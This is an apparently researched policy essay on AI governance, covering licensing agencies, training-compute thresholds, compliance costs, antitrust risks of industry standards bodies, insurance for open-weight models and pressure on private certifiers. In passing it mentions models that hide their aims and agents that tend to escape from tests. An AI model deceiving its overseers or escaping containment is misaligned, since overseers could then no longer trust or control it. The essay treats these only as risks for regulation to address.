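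An agency also needs to know whether a precaution works. It can learn a lot about containment by having experts try to break it. Telling whether a model is hiding its aims would be much harder. If developers had to prove that it isn't, the agency might end up forbidding every advanced model or accepting tests that prove very little.

An agency could therefore require protection against the wrong accident. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open. An agency could also approve a dangerous model and make its users less cautious, or block a safe one that would have helped researchers find a cure. Officials are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a cure that never appeared, so they may block too many models. Pressure from a rich industry could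 instead lead them to approve too many.

Stopping the wrong developers could increase the risk. If an agency halted the four careful developers but had no power over the reckless one, customers and researchers might move to the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. An order to stop is safest when the agency can apply the same standard to every developer.

Insurers that overestimate a risk lose customers, whereas an agency can repeat the same mistake for years. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing the range of probabilities behind each order and letting the order expire unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Mistakenly stopping a model would then delay it by some months, which could be serious if the model would have saved lives. But the agency could still correct that mistake, whereas it might have no chance to correct a mistaken release.

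## Do private arrangements disperse power or entrench the largest firms?

An agency with the power to block dangerous models can also use it to block safe ones that compete with a favoured company. Many critics of licensing accept that AI has serious risks but fear this power more, because whoever captures the agency decides who may build AI.

David Sacks has made the charge repeatedly. In August he called Hassabis's proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that the body wouldn't really be self-regulating, because it would report to the government and approve models before release. In October he warned that a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted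 in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. The bill's threshold of 10^25 training operations is about a hundredth of what leading models now use. Sacks argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He added that a start-up that fine-tunes (further trains) somebody else's open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

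### Who would pay the fixed costs?

Training costs give a rough idea of who might cross the threshold. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, costs $140 million, and one of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion. Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. A well-funded start-up could afford a run of that size today, and more start-ups will be able to as chips get cheaper.

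But the framework Anthropic published in June had a second test, which exempted developers with modest AI revenue and research budgets. Anthropic has answered the charge of regulatory capture before by pointing to exemptions for small developers in the laws it supported. If the bill keeps the second test, Sacks's start-up is exempt no matter how large a model it fine-tunes, but if the bill drops it, Sacks has a good case. Legislators could then partly address his objection by copying the European Commission, whose 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third would be about $5 million of chip time, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

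The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five Theses on AI* argues that compulsory safety tests and disclosure are neither regulatory capture nor a meaningful barrier to entry when a training run costs $100 million or more. That's persuasive for runs of 10^26 operations, but at 10^25 it depends on the price of the tests. If a proper audit cost $20 million, as in the earlier example of a levy on developers, the start-up would pay more for the audit than it did for the training.

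The cost of meeting regulatory requirements varies widely between industries. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, said it spent over $500 million preparing its first application for design approval. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and the Food and Drug Administration can waive it for a small company's first application. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That study concerned products such as hiring software, so the cost for frontier AI developers is probably much higher. California hasn't yet designated any IVOs, so nobody has paid for an audit by one.

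Europe's privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can help large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

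A weak rule can also burden small firms without restraining large ones, since a company with hundreds of lawyers can easily keep a separate set of documents for regulators. thezvi worries that a determined company could game the risk reports Amodei wants, and notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law in addition to its own.

Sacks is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of him by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. That interest doesn't make his argument wrong, any more than Anthropic's market position makes Amodei's wrong. The harder problem is that a small company with enough computing power could cause as much harm as a large one, so an exemption based on revenue protects competition but leaves a gap in safety. A better rule would exempt small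 firms from fees and most paperwork, require tests of any model with dangerous abilities, and fund the small firms' tests with a levy on the large ones.

### When rivals write the standard

According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A single company doesn't need it, but competitors that agree to slow down together are restricting what they offer, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent.

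Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who drafts the rules, who may take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting", as he wrote in a blog post quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

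Such a body could hurt Cohere without naming it, through decisions that might each have a credible safety reason. For example, it could require a test that takes more chips than Cohere owns, or certify so few auditors that they only have time for the founders' models.

Private certification has faced an antitrust challenge in the United States before. In the 1950s, the American Gas Association, whose members included makers of rival burners, refused its seal of approval to a burner made by a company called Radiant. Gas companies wouldn't supply gas for a burner without the seal. The Supreme Court let Radiant's antitrust suit go ahead in 1961.

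The National Fire Protection Association, whose codes have probably saved many lives, had a similar problem in 1980. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The safety question was real, since burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but a jury still found that the leading steel pipe maker had unreasonably restrained trade, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1988.

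OpenAI believes the companies need no antitrust waiver to work together on safety. That is probably right for shared tests and incident reports. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and differs from information about prices or business plans. A warning that a certain kind of agent tends to escape from tests is technical in much the same way.

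An agreement to delay models is much riskier. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because competitors may not decide that competition is bad for the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

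Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over a particular plan. A favourable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so Cohere could still sue. A waiting period set by statute would avoid much of this risk, because companies could comply without making an agreement with one another.

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in 2004. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition, and bodies that notify the government face lighter damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests and have an appeals process. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. A Standards Authority that three companies controlled might not qualify. It would have a better claim to the protection, and a better answer to Gomez, if it gave smaller developers, customers and independent scientists enough votes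 to block a self-serving rule.

### When an insurer can refuse

Compulsory insurance can turn underwriters into a licensing authority, as the Larch example showed. An insurer owned by an applicant's competitors might use that power to protect them. Around 1980, a malpractice insurer owned by doctors in Tennessee decided to stop covering a doctor who had agreed to work with independent nurse-midwives. The midwives needed a doctor to back them up, and they competed with other doctors. The FTC intervened, and in 1983 the insurer accepted an order that barred it from treating doctors this way. The largest AI developers would face a similar temptation if they owned the mutual that Trout favours and a smaller developer asked it for cover.

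Even an insurer with no such motive could refuse to cover developers of open-weight models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei wrote in July that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to these models or to "monitor their usage". An insurer would see the same difficulty. If Larch's hosted model starts to cause claims, the insurer can demand a repair or raise the premium next year. But once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it nor the insurer can repair the copies.

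Suppose each kind of model causes expected damages of $10 million a year. Larch buys cover one year at a time and pays for it from what its users spend. If the law makes an open-weight developer liable for five years after release, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, the developer takes on $50 million of expected damages on the first day. It may earn nothing from most of the model's users, so a university laboratory in that position would probably not publish the model.

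The best reply is that premiums should reflect risk, and a model that nobody can withdraw after release may be riskier. If releasing it does more harm than good, the premium should discourage the release. But insurers also charge more when they can't measure a risk. If the true expected damages are $10 million a year and insurers ask for $40 million because they can't see how people use the model, the premium could stop a worthwhile release. Most of an open model's benefits also go to people other than its developer, so the developer may be unable to afford even a fair premium.

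Insurers could learn more by testing each model before release with its safeguards removed, as a criminal might use it. A model that still can't help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen should be cheap to insure, whether or not its weights are public. This would be fairer than charging every open-weight developer as if it had built the most dangerous model.

Restrictions on open weights would affect many businesses. After the White House accused a Chinese start-up of stealing American capabilities, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led a public letter opposing such restrictions. It gained more than 270 signatories in two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic didn't. The Little Tech Association sent a separate letter on behalf of 179 start-ups, many of which want cheap foreign models as an alternative to the leading laboratories' more expensive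 ones.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that sufficiently capable models should undergo the same tests whether open or closed. He wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also warned of regulatory capture, and notes that his position protects Meta's open models. Equal tests would still affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer that fails can add a filter on its servers, while an open one has to change the model itself, because anyone running an open model can remove a filter.

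### Pressure on a private judge

Officials may put pressure on private certifiers, even though critics of licensing hope that certifiers will keep politicians away from decisions about particular models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules.

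Pressure on a certifier could be harder to see. Suppose an official angry with Larch hints to its certifier that the state will soon decide whether to renew the certifier's licence. The certifier then finds fault with Larch's containment, and Larch learns only that a private firm has changed its opinion.

The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged similar treatment. It said New York's financial regulator told Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that such a threat, if the NRA could prove it, would violate the First Amendment. The following year an appeals court held that the regulator was immune from damages. A company in Larch's position could therefore spend years in court and gain very little, even with the law on its side.

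If a federal agency withdrew Larch's licence, it would generally have to give reasons that a court could review, and Larch could request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. A private certifier usually doesn't have to give such reasons or respond to such requests. Courts have mostly held that even FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, isn't part of the government for constitutional purposes, though the securities laws require it to give members a fair hearing.

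Some other law may fill the gap. In 2000 California's Supreme Court held that an insurer with enough power over a doctor's livelihood had to treat him fairly before dropping him from its list of approved doctors. Larch might use that precedent against a dominant certifier. Legislators could more simply require every certifier to give written reasons, hear appeals and publish any contact with officials about a particular developer. Findings that could help an attacker would have to stay secret under any of these systems.

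### What happens when a developer disagrees?

The table compares the arrangements from the point of view of a developer that thinks it has been treated unfairly.

| | Public licence | One industry body | Several competing certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Potentially very high, but government can exempt small firms or waive fees | Dues, and tests that larger rivals may have designed | The certifier's fee, which competition may lower if enough firms are qualified |
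| Right of appeal | Usually to a court | Whatever the body's rules or its public overseer provide; perhaps an antitrust suit | A second certifier, if the law lets the developer change |
| Transparency | Public-records law, with exceptions for secrets | Whatever members agree to publish, unless the law requires more | The same, though outsiders can compare certifiers that publish results |
| Ease of replacement | Usually needs legislation or new leadership | Easy to leave if voluntary, hard if the law makes membership compulsory | Easy to change certifier, unless only one or two have approval |

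People can abandon a bad private rule more easily than they can repeal a statute, as supporters of private rules say, but only until the law starts to rely on it. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise certain credit rating agencies for use in its rules. It approved few newcomers, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Congress made it easier to register in 2006 and in 2010 told regulators to stop relying on ratings, but the same three companies still issue the great majority of them. California could create a similar problem if it designated two or three IVOs in 2027 and courts and insurers came to expect their reports.

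Competition among certifiers lets developers avoid unfair certifiers, but also strict ones. Suppose each certifier wrongly rejects 10% of safe models and wrongly approves 10% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If rejected developers can try a second certifier, the share of safe models blocked falls from 10% to 1%, but the share of dangerous models approved rises from 10% to 19%.

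An appeal to an agency or a court would involve the same tradeoff if the second reviewer started from scratch. A better appeal would go to a certifier that the developer hadn't chosen, which would have to read the first certifier's evidence and publicly explain any disagreement. Larch could then get a rejection overturned if it was made to please a competitor or an official, but it couldn't avoid the evidence against its model by hiring another certifier.
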